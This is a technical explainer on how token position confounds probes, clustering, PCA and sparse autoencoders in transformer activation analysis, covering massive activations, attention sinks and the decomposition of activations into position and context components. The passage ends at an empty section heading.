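# Token position as a confound in transformer activation analysis: measuring it, removing it and checking the result

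## What a position confound is

A position confound is a result that seems to be about the meaning of a text but comes, wholly or partly, from where the words are in it. The problem arises in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, when researchers analyze transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. They record a transformer's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and search them for concepts such as topic, truthfulness or confidence. Activations depend on both meaning and position. Position sometimes accounts for nearly all the variation in the data, and the usual methods of analysis do not separate its effect from that of meaning.

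### From text to a table of activations

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its index in the sequence, counted from 0. Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0 of every text. Llama models have one by default, but Qwen models do not.

The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the effect of one block as

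$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

The block $F_i$ computes an update from the current vectors and adds it back to them. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Recording these activations over many texts gives a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Delisle and Tan (2026) used five million rows per model in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The table does not include each token's position unless the researcher adds it.

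Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the candidate tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and adds up the candidates' values using those weights. Because the model's task is to predict what comes next, a causal mask limits the candidates to the token itself and the ones before it. A token at position $i$ therefore spreads its attention over $i+1$ candidates. If all candidates matched equally well, the token at position 1 would give each one a weight of 1/2, and the token at position 99 would give each one 1/100. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself. The mask therefore treats positions differently even in a model with no other information about order.

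The RMSNorm in the formula rescales a vector $h$ of $d$ coordinates to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, which gives every vector the same length. LayerNorm, the older variant in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. (Both usually have learned scales, which don't affect the argument here.) Each block therefore works almost entirely on an activation's direction rather than its length. The researcher's table usually holds the vectors from before this step, so an activation a thousand times longer than its neighbours keeps its full length in the table, even though the next block receives it at ordinary length.

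Models also need some deliberate encoding of order. GPT-2 uses learned position encoding: training produces one vector for each position, and the model adds it to the token's vector at the very start, so position is in the residual stream from the first layer on. Llama, Qwen and Mistral use rotary encoding, which leaves the residual stream alone. Inside attention, it rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position. Rotating a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ gives the inner product

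$$\langle R(m)q,\; R(n)k\rangle = q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k$$

which depends on the two positions only through their difference.

Rotary encoding weakens the trace of absolute position but does not remove it. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compared versions of NeoBERT, an encoder (a model in which tokens attend in both directions), by predicting each token's absolute position from its activation. The R² (the share of the variation in position that the prediction accounts for) was 0.99 in the first two layers with absolute encoding, and between 0.06 and 0.32 across the layers with rotary encoding. For models with a causal mask, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They traced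 them to the mask, which gives later tokens more candidates to attend to, and to position-dependent content in the residual stream, which starts from the token at position 0.

### What the analyses do with the table

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. The researcher adds a column of labels to the table, fits the probe on some texts and tests it on others. For a yes-or-no property the usual linear probe is

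$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a learned direction, $b$ a learned offset and $p$ the predicted probability. Good predictions on new texts mean that the label is linearly decodable, and nothing more specific than that. The fitting procedure will use any direction that helps, including one that tracks position.

Without using labels, clustering groups rows that lie close together. The researcher then reads the texts in each group and names it. Euclidean distance, the usual measure of closeness, is computed from the sum of squared differences across all coordinates, so a single coordinate with values in the thousands can determine the grouping.

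Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row and finds the direction along which the remaining rows vary most, called the first principal component, or PC1. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA ranks components only by their share of the total variance, so a high-ranking component can still be uninteresting.

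A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The entries of the dictionary are called latents, and the hope is that each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries have four times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, with at most 64 in use on any token. The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

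$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

with $x$ the activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. Variance explained is 1 minus the FVU. Suppose PC1 holds 99% of the variance, and an SAE rebuilds PC1 perfectly but misses half of everything else. Its FVU is 0.005, so the researcher can report 99.5% of variance explained. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute a content FVU, which removes PC1 from both the error and the variance. In this example it is 0.5.

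### When position becomes a confound

Confounds cause a similar problem in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to recognise a disease from scans. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, so a successful prediction may reflect head motion instead of anything in the brain, as Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, treat this as a basic limitation of the method, because a classifier can be accurate without researchers knowing which source of information it used.

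Position confounds an analysis of activations when it both influences the activation and correlates with the label or structure under study. Position influences activations in practically every transformer. The correlation depends on the data, and a careful design can sometimes prevent it. In one task in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a prompt lists 20 boxes with an object in each, and a probe has to name the object from the activation at the box's label. Because the objects change places at random from prompt to prompt, position doesn't help the probe name the object, however strongly the activation encodes position.

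In natural text, labels usually correlate with token position. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for "the model is confident" and labels every token in a set of 100-token answers as confident or hesitant. Answers tend to start with hedges and end with conclusions, so suppose also that 80% of the confident tokens fall in the second half and 80% of the hesitant ones in the first. The rule "confident from position 50 onwards" is then right 80% of the time without using the activations. This rule is a position-only baseline, and because it reaches 80%, a probe with the same accuracy on these data gives no evidence that it detects confidence.

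*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) contains a real example of a position confound. The team studied three reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its trace, the team appended a prompt asking for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They split the proposals into high and low confidence at the median and took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a confidence direction. But stated confidence tends to rise over the trace. On a scale where the first proposal in a trace is at 0 and the last is at 1, the high-confidence proposals came about 0.27 later on average, so the direction might have encoded only how late a proposal came.

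Rebuilding the direction from groups with the same mix of early and late proposals shrank the gap by 83%, to about 0.05. Adding or subtracting the new direction still had 89% of the original's effect on how likely the model was to backtrack, so lateness explains little of that effect. The matching is fairly coarse, though, because it counts proposals rather than tokens and uses only four bins.

Position explained little of the probes' performance in another case where it was a plausible confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's written-out working into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Copies from early in the working succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by inferring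 position. To test for this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the real probes reached 0.84.

Clustering, PCA and SAEs use no labels, so there are none to shuffle. These methods pick up whatever varies most, and the confound enters when the researcher gives a cluster or latent a semantic name. The correlation with position may also be genuine. If a model becomes more confident because it has done more of the work, removing everything that tracks position also removes some of the confidence.

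### Outlier tokens and gradual change

Position shows up in activations in two forms. The first is very large activations on a few tokens. In most models, the token at position 0 has values in a few fixed coordinates that are orders of magnitude above the typical value. These values are massive activations, and a token that has them is an outlier token. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of the items became outliers. The same items were rarely outliers at later positions, although full stops and line breaks sometimes are. Outlier tokens are often also attention sinks, which receive much of the attention from later tokens regardless of what the sink token means.

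A few such rows are enough to account for most of the variance in a table. If each sequence has 128 tokens, and the first activation is 100 times as long as the others and always points the same way, that one direction holds about 99% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured ten real models and found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

The other form is a gradual change across all the remaining tokens. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each position over thousands of sequences. These means follow a smooth curve through a few dimensions, and the effect is much larger in GPT-2 and BERT than in Llama 2. No single token's activation looks unusual. Tokens at positions 200 and 201 are shifted by almost the same amount, but tokens at positions 20 and 400 differ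 in a consistent way that a probe can learn.

A remedy for one form can fail on the other. Outlier tokens are few, so a researcher can often exclude them if they are at the expected positions. Excluding position 0 lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gradual change affects every row, so excluding rows doesn't remove it. The natural remedy is to estimate the shift at each position and subtract it.

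Subtracting the position mean works badly when outliers appear at different positions in different texts. Suppose that in one sequence out of a hundred, a line break at position 7 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate, while the other 99 sequences have values near 0 there. The position mean is about 10, so after subtraction the outlier is still about 990, and the 99 ordinary tokens have shifted to about -10. It is therefore safer to deal with outliers before estimating any gradual effect of position.

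In practice the work goes in this order:

1. Measure both effects in the particular model, layer and dataset, since all three make a difference.
2. Decide whether position threatens the question at hand, or is part of it, as it would be in a study of attention sinks.
3. Remove what has to go, outliers first.
4. Run the probe, clustering, PCA or SAE.
5. Check the result against a position-only baseline, and test whether position is still decodable from the cleaned activations.

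## Why the first token has extreme activations

In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, most tokens have activations of nearly the same length at any given layer. Each layer makes these activations about 4.5% longer, which compounds to a fivefold increase between layers 5 and 41. The activation at position 0, where GPT-2's end-of-text token serves as a BOS token, grows far faster and becomes much longer than the others within the first few layers.

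Normalization is a plausible explanation for the steady climb. Each block reads activations rescaled to a standard length, so its input doesn't directly show how large a vector would cancel something an earlier layer wrote. It is easier to write new content slightly larger, which makes the old content proportionally smaller. This argument doesn't apply to a BOS token at position 0, which can't attend to any other token. Its activation is the same in every text, so training can find weights that add a very large vector in one layer and cancel it in a later one. This explanation of why the two lines differ is a conjecture, but researchers know much more about how the large vector arises.

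### Massive activations and attention sinks

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues showed that language models give most of their attention to the first token, and named this pattern the attention sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected it to extreme values in the residual stream. In one middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The extreme values fall in coordinates 1415 and 2533 whatever the text. The paper defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude, and most later work uses this definition.

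To test whether the model needs these values, the team overwrote them in the layer where they first appear. Setting just four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting the same values to their averages over 100 texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so the largest numbers in a table of activations mostly mark which rows are outlier tokens.

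Not every model depends so heavily on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. On one set of texts, zeroing these activations raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 6.9 to 172, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no reliable way to predict which models would be badly affected.

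Outlier tokens become attention sinks in the layer after their massive activations appear, and later tokens receive nearly the same vector from them every time. A common explanation is that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token that always returns the same vector does little harm. The first token is a natural candidate because it is the only one that every other token can attend to.

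### How the extreme value arises

Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a different team from the one that named massive activations, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models. It begins with the causal mask. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever its query and key. For this token, the attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

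$$\mathrm{Attn}(h_0) = \sum_{j} W_O^{(j)\top} W_V^{(j)\top} h_0 = W_{VO}^{\top} h_0$$

Here $h_0$ is the normalized activation, $W_V^{(j)}$ produces the value in head $j$, and $W_O^{(j)}$ writes the result back to the residual stream. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every text. Each later token instead receives a mixture of several tokens' values, in proportions that depend on the text.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use a small model to show how the lack of mixing makes position 0 recognisable. Suppose that all values have length 1 and share a common component, so that two different values have an average inner product of $\alpha^2$. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to candidate $i$, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

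$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At position 0 the squared attention weights sum to 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 10 candidates, they sum to 1/10, and the attention output tends to be shorter because the parts that the values don't share largely cancel out. Measurements in the first attention block of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token, follow this pattern. The output's average length is 0.87 at position 0, 0.82 at position 1, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. But the drop from position 0 to position 1 is only about 6%, so length alone looks like a weak way to tell the first token from the second. The direction of the output probably matters more.

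In the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, direction is what counts. The fixed matrix turns first tokens towards one particular direction, called the trigger direction, and a feed-forward block near the start of the network amplifies whatever lies along it. The block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}h\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The block multiplies two quantities that both depend on $h$, so its output can grow with the square of its input. For an output coordinate $k$ that carries a massive activation, the result is approximately

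$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star^{\top}h)^2$$

with $s_\star$ the trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ a very large constant that depends only on the weights. A token with twice as much of its activation along $s_\star$ gets four times the output, while a token at right angles to it gets almost nothing. The affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction. That explains why they become large together, and why the ratios between them hardly vary.

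The block adds its output to the residual stream, where it persists because later blocks write values to the same coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more blocks near the end then cancel it by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the feed-forward block of layer 2 and disappear in that of layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, they last from layer 7 to the final two layers, 35 and 36. A researcher who records activations only before or after these layers will not see them.

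Normalization then makes the outlier tokens nearly identical to one another. For example, an activation might have 4,096 coordinates, two with the values 2,600 and -1,500 and the rest around 0.5. Its length is about 3,000, and RMSNorm rescales it to 64, the square root of 4,096. The two large values become about 55 and -32, and the others shrink to about 0.01. In an ordinary token whose coordinates are all around 0.5, RMSNorm would raise them to around 1. The next block therefore receives very little from the outlier token except two numbers in a fixed ratio.

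Each attention head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, so the outlier token's key is also nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the first token acts as a sink in those heads. In other heads, attention depends on the content of the text as usual.

This account fits the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which the share of vocabulary items that became outliers at position 0 ranged from 98.4% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings (input vectors) had barely changed from their random starting values during training. Peng and colleagues cite more direct evidence from another team, which turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink just by blocking it from attending to earlier tokens.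 Having no earlier tokens to attend to therefore seems to matter more than being at position 0.

### Disagreements about the amplifier

Two other papers from 2026 locate the cause differently. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls the effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. In one of their random token sequences, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and values below 2 in magnitude in all the others. The other tokens had values of about 1 or less in coordinate 894.

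They tested the idea by feeding the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number in the vector to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also changed the value at coordinate 894 while the model processed ten sentences. Lowering it from its usual 8.8 to -7.5 or below removed the massive activations, but the first token still received 46% of the attention in the next layer, down from 89%. The coordinate therefore controls the massive activations in this model, but much of the attention on the first token remains without them.

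Mao and colleagues also challenge the assumption, used in the formula with $\lambda_k$, that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for outlier tokens. They compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six models. The assumption held approximately only in Llama-2-7B, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23, and the output vector's length was 16% of the input's.

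The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived their formula for Llama 2 7B and said that other models differ in the details. Mao and colleagues also arrive at quadratic growth. If one input coordinate has a very large value $x$, SiLU passes some intermediate numbers almost unchanged and turns the rest into zero, and the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. Their version doesn't need the assumption that fails in Qwen, and it is easier to use because watching one coordinate is simpler than estimating a direction. The two accounts would agree in any model whose trigger direction lies almost entirely along one coordinate.

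*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the normalization just before the feed-forward block. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation is concentrated in coordinates with large scales, so it comes out of this step much longer than other tokens' activations. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave these scales out because they can be folded into the next weight matrix without changing the result, so part of the difference is only in which step the scales are assigned to. The findings themselves also differ. Shi and colleagues attribute the effect to a single layer in each model, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two amplifying blocks, in consecutive layers, in Qwen2.5 7B.

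Extreme activations can also arise without this particular feed-forward design. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with simple linear layers instead, or with attention only, activations still grew gradually over many layers, reaching 600 to 700.

### Outliers at other positions

"Drop the first token" would be a complete remedy if outliers occurred only there, but in many models they don't. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by where they found massive activations:

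- In Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the starting token has them.
- In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break in the text has them as well.
- In Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

The mechanism also fits delimiters. Unlike the first token, full stops and line breaks can attend to earlier tokens, but according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, they attend mostly to themselves in several heads of the early layers. The same nearly fixed transformation then pushes them towards the trigger direction.

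Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had clear massive activations with a BOS token and none without it. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without BOS. Activations from the same model can therefore be quite different in a study that omits the BOS token and one that includes it.

Mistral-7B shows a similar dependence in its attention. Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads in which position 0 receives more than 30% of the attention. Removing the BOS token lowered this share from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing it made no difference after the first two layers. They attribute Mistral's larger drop to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text. The first token often falls outside this window, so training puts less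 pressure on the model to build a sink from position alone, and the model relies on recognising BOS instead. The measure covers only position 0, and the 2024 findings on Mistral-7B suggest that some of the sinks may have moved to punctuation.

A model can also learn to use another early token as the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) tested this by putting a fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. It reports that the fixed token replaced the first token as the sink when it was at position 2, but that the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was more than about 16 tokens from the start.

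Massive activations sometimes occur on ordinary content words too. Owen and colleagues saw them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes large values in every token's representation in Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only a few tokens in Qwen2.5 are outliers, unless the two papers define the term differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues treat coordinates that are moderately large on most tokens as a separate phenomenon, called outlier features. In Llama-2-7B and 13B, they found no overlap between these coordinates and the ones with massive activations. Excluding tokens would not remove the effect of a coordinate that is large on every token.

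This variation helps to explain why excluding position 0 removes the dominant component in some models and leaves it almost untouched in others.

### Training models without them

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but training experiments can separate them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They recorded the largest activation value and the sink ratio, which is the share of attention heads where some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

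| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: normalization before each block (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm: normalization before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with input normalization only for queries and keys (QKNorm) | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, computed from the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
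| One gate per head, the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The two sandwich designs reduce the largest value to about a seventh and a fortieth of the baseline, yet the sinks hardly change. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately instead of rescaling the whole vector, also removes most of the extreme values, while the sink ratio goes up. An attention sink therefore doesn't need a massive activation. Changing the learning rate and other training settings alone moved the largest value between about 1,400 and 12,300, but the reduced values in the table are well below that range, except for the gate that is the same for all inputs.

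In the last row, the opposite happens. When the team left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, the sink ratio fell to 13% and the largest value rose tenfold. They conclude that sinks mainly help with prediction from short contexts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the team measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models were never directly trained to predict at positions that early.

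Gated attention reduces both attention sinks and extreme activations. A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a number computed from the current token's activation. This can switch the head off directly, which makes a sink token less necessary. A gate with a fixed value left the sinks almost as strong as before, so the gate has to depend on the input. In a model with about a billion parameters, Peng and colleagues also found that gating lowered the share of heads with a sink at position 0 from 54% to 0.5%. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation was 17,536 in a model without gates, on the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated version.

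Gates had a weaker effect on the sinks in other experiments, so a gated model can still have a first-token sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a gate reduced the massive activations from 74.9 to 36.2 on average, but attention on the sink fell by no more than the variation between training runs. It also cites an earlier experiment with the gate directly after the value computation, in which the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125 but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. The gate's placement may explain the different results.

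Giving the model an explicit place to put unused attention has had mixed results. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and value to each head of GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared. Owen and colleagues reproduced this for GPT-2, but in a one-billion-parameter Llama model the largest activation stayed about the same, at 1,512 compared with 1,416. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the learned sink from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in which the first token remained the dominant sink in several heads. The final design omits the learned sink.

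### Which recent models have massive activations

Most open models released recently still have extreme activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models and model versions from eight families, and found that 20 met the 2024 criterion. The table lists some of these models, with the largest value at a representative layer and the median magnitude in the same token's activation.

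| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 245,760 | 86.5 | 2,800 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | yes |
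| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | yes |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,800 | yes |

The count of 20 may be slightly too high. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B passed, but their listed medians give ratios of only about 60 and 740. The broad pattern doesn't depend on these two models. Qwen3.5 has much smaller values than Qwen3, and Gemma 3 has by far the largest. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, a clear exception from an earlier generation.

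Larger models usually have larger values than smaller ones in the same family, but size is a poor guide across families. Gemma 3 4B's values are seven times as large as Qwen3-32B's. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, had values 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. That comparison covers only two pairs of models, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

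The results for Gemma 3 and gpt-oss make it hard to predict massive activations from the architecture. Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after its blocks, much like the sandwich design that worked well in the training experiments. But the learned scale in the second normalization can make the output large again, and Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced Gemma 3's extreme values to this step. gpt-oss-20b has a learned sink but still reaches an activation of 43,008. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows that massive activations also occur in models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute.

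The effect also depends on how long a model has been trained. In Peng and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model, 36% of heads had a position-0 sink after 20 billion tokens, and 77% did after 100 billion. In Ling-mini, the largest value rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Small research models with short training runs can therefore show a weaker effect than the models they stand in for. Instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, left the middle layers of Qwen2.5 almost unchanged.

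A model that fails the criterion can still have activations large enough to distort an analysis. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates that are mostly around 5, and one of them is 956, as in Qwen3.5-9B, that coordinate accounts for about 90% of the squared length. The criterion compares a value with the median, whereas distances and variances depend on the value's square. Values as large as Gemma 3's can also become infinities when saved in float16, a common 16-bit format that can't store numbers much above 65,000.

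The survey also covers only the size of the largest values, not their positions. To find which rows of a table are affected, a researcher has to check the activation length at each token, using the same BOS setting and layer as the planned analysis.

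## How position is encoded in the rest of the sequence

The gradual effect of position on ordinary tokens doesn't depend on massive activations, and it appears even in models that have no position encoding.

### Separating position from text

Song and Zhong treat the table of activations as a two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for separating the effects of two factors. The factors here are a token's position $t$ and the sequence $c$ that it belongs to. For $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each, they write every activation as

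$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

with

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the activations. The position component $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the context component $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over sequence $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains of an activation after subtracting these three terms.

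For example, suppose activations have a single coordinate, with the values 1, 2 and 6 in one sequence and 5, 8 and 8 in another. The overall average is 5. The position means are 3, 5 and 7, so the position components are -2, 0 and 2. The two sequences average 3 and 7, so the context components are -2 and 2. The second value of the first sequence is 2, which equals 5 + 0 - 2 - 1, where the final -1 is the residual. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 44, of which position contributes 16, context 24 and the residuals 4. Position therefore accounts for 36% of the variance. The squares add up like this whenever every sequence has a value at every position, because the position components and the context components each sum to zero.

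The context component mostly reflects a document's topic. The residual contains the meaning of a particular token, which is often what a probe is meant to detect, as well as interactions between position and text. If position shifts activations one way in prose and another way in code, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ contains only the average of the two shifts. The method can't separate these interactions from the token's own content, because each combination of sequence and position occurs only once.

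### The shape and size of the position component

Song and Zhong applied this to four pretrained models, using 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens and leaving out the first token. The position components trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. To measure its smoothness, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of positions and split the grid of similarities into low- and high-frequency waves. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the grid. The curve persists when the text consists of random tokens, so it isn't just a result of the way documents usually begin and end. Its smoothness does depend on the training data, since the ten lowest frequencies account for only about half of the grid in a small transformer trained only on addition problems.

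The table gives averages over the layers for ordinary web text.

| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi: attention scores fall with distance | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 |

The relative norm is easy to misread as a share of the variance. It is the ratio

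$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}}{\lVert M\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}}$$

where $M$ contains every activation minus the overall average, and $P$ contains the matching position components. The operator norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$ is a matrix's largest singular value, and its square is proportional to the variance along the matrix's strongest direction. The ratio therefore compares the strongest position direction with PC1 of the whole table.

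In layer 6 of GPT-2, the relative norm is 0.98, so the strongest position direction has 96% as much variance as PC1. But Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held only 3.9% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 when the first token was excluded. According to another of Song and Zhong's measurements, all the position directions together have about 1.9 times the variance of the strongest one. From these figures, position would account for roughly 7% of the variance. The estimate is rough because the two teams used different texts and sequence lengths, but it is far below 98%.

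Learned encoding gives larger values because it puts position into the residual stream directly. In GPT-2, the relative norm is 1.00 before the first layer and stays above 0.97 until layer 8. It then falls to 0.08 in layer 12, the last layer, where predicting the next token no longer requires much position information. Activations after the first layer are almost at right angles to the embeddings, so the model must write position again in new directions rather than simply pass the original position vectors along.

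BLOOM and Llama 2 apply their encodings inside attention, so position can enter the residual stream only through the blocks' outputs. Before the first layer, their relative norms are 0.01 and 0.04, probably noise from averaging a limited number of sequences. BLOOM's value rises to 0.59 by the last layer measured.

Llama 2's value of 0.14 may have little to do with gradual change. After the first layer, nearly all the variance of its position components lies along one direction, and the relative norm barely changes from layer to layer. This looks more like a massive activation than a curve. The model's other outlier token, the first full stop or line break, usually comes early in a sequence, so it would raise the early position means even with position 0 excluded. It would also inflate the denominator of the relative norm, which could hide a gradual effect.

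The position and context components are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In Llama 2 the similarity is 0.19, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors, so the two components are less cleanly separated.

### How position arises without position vectors

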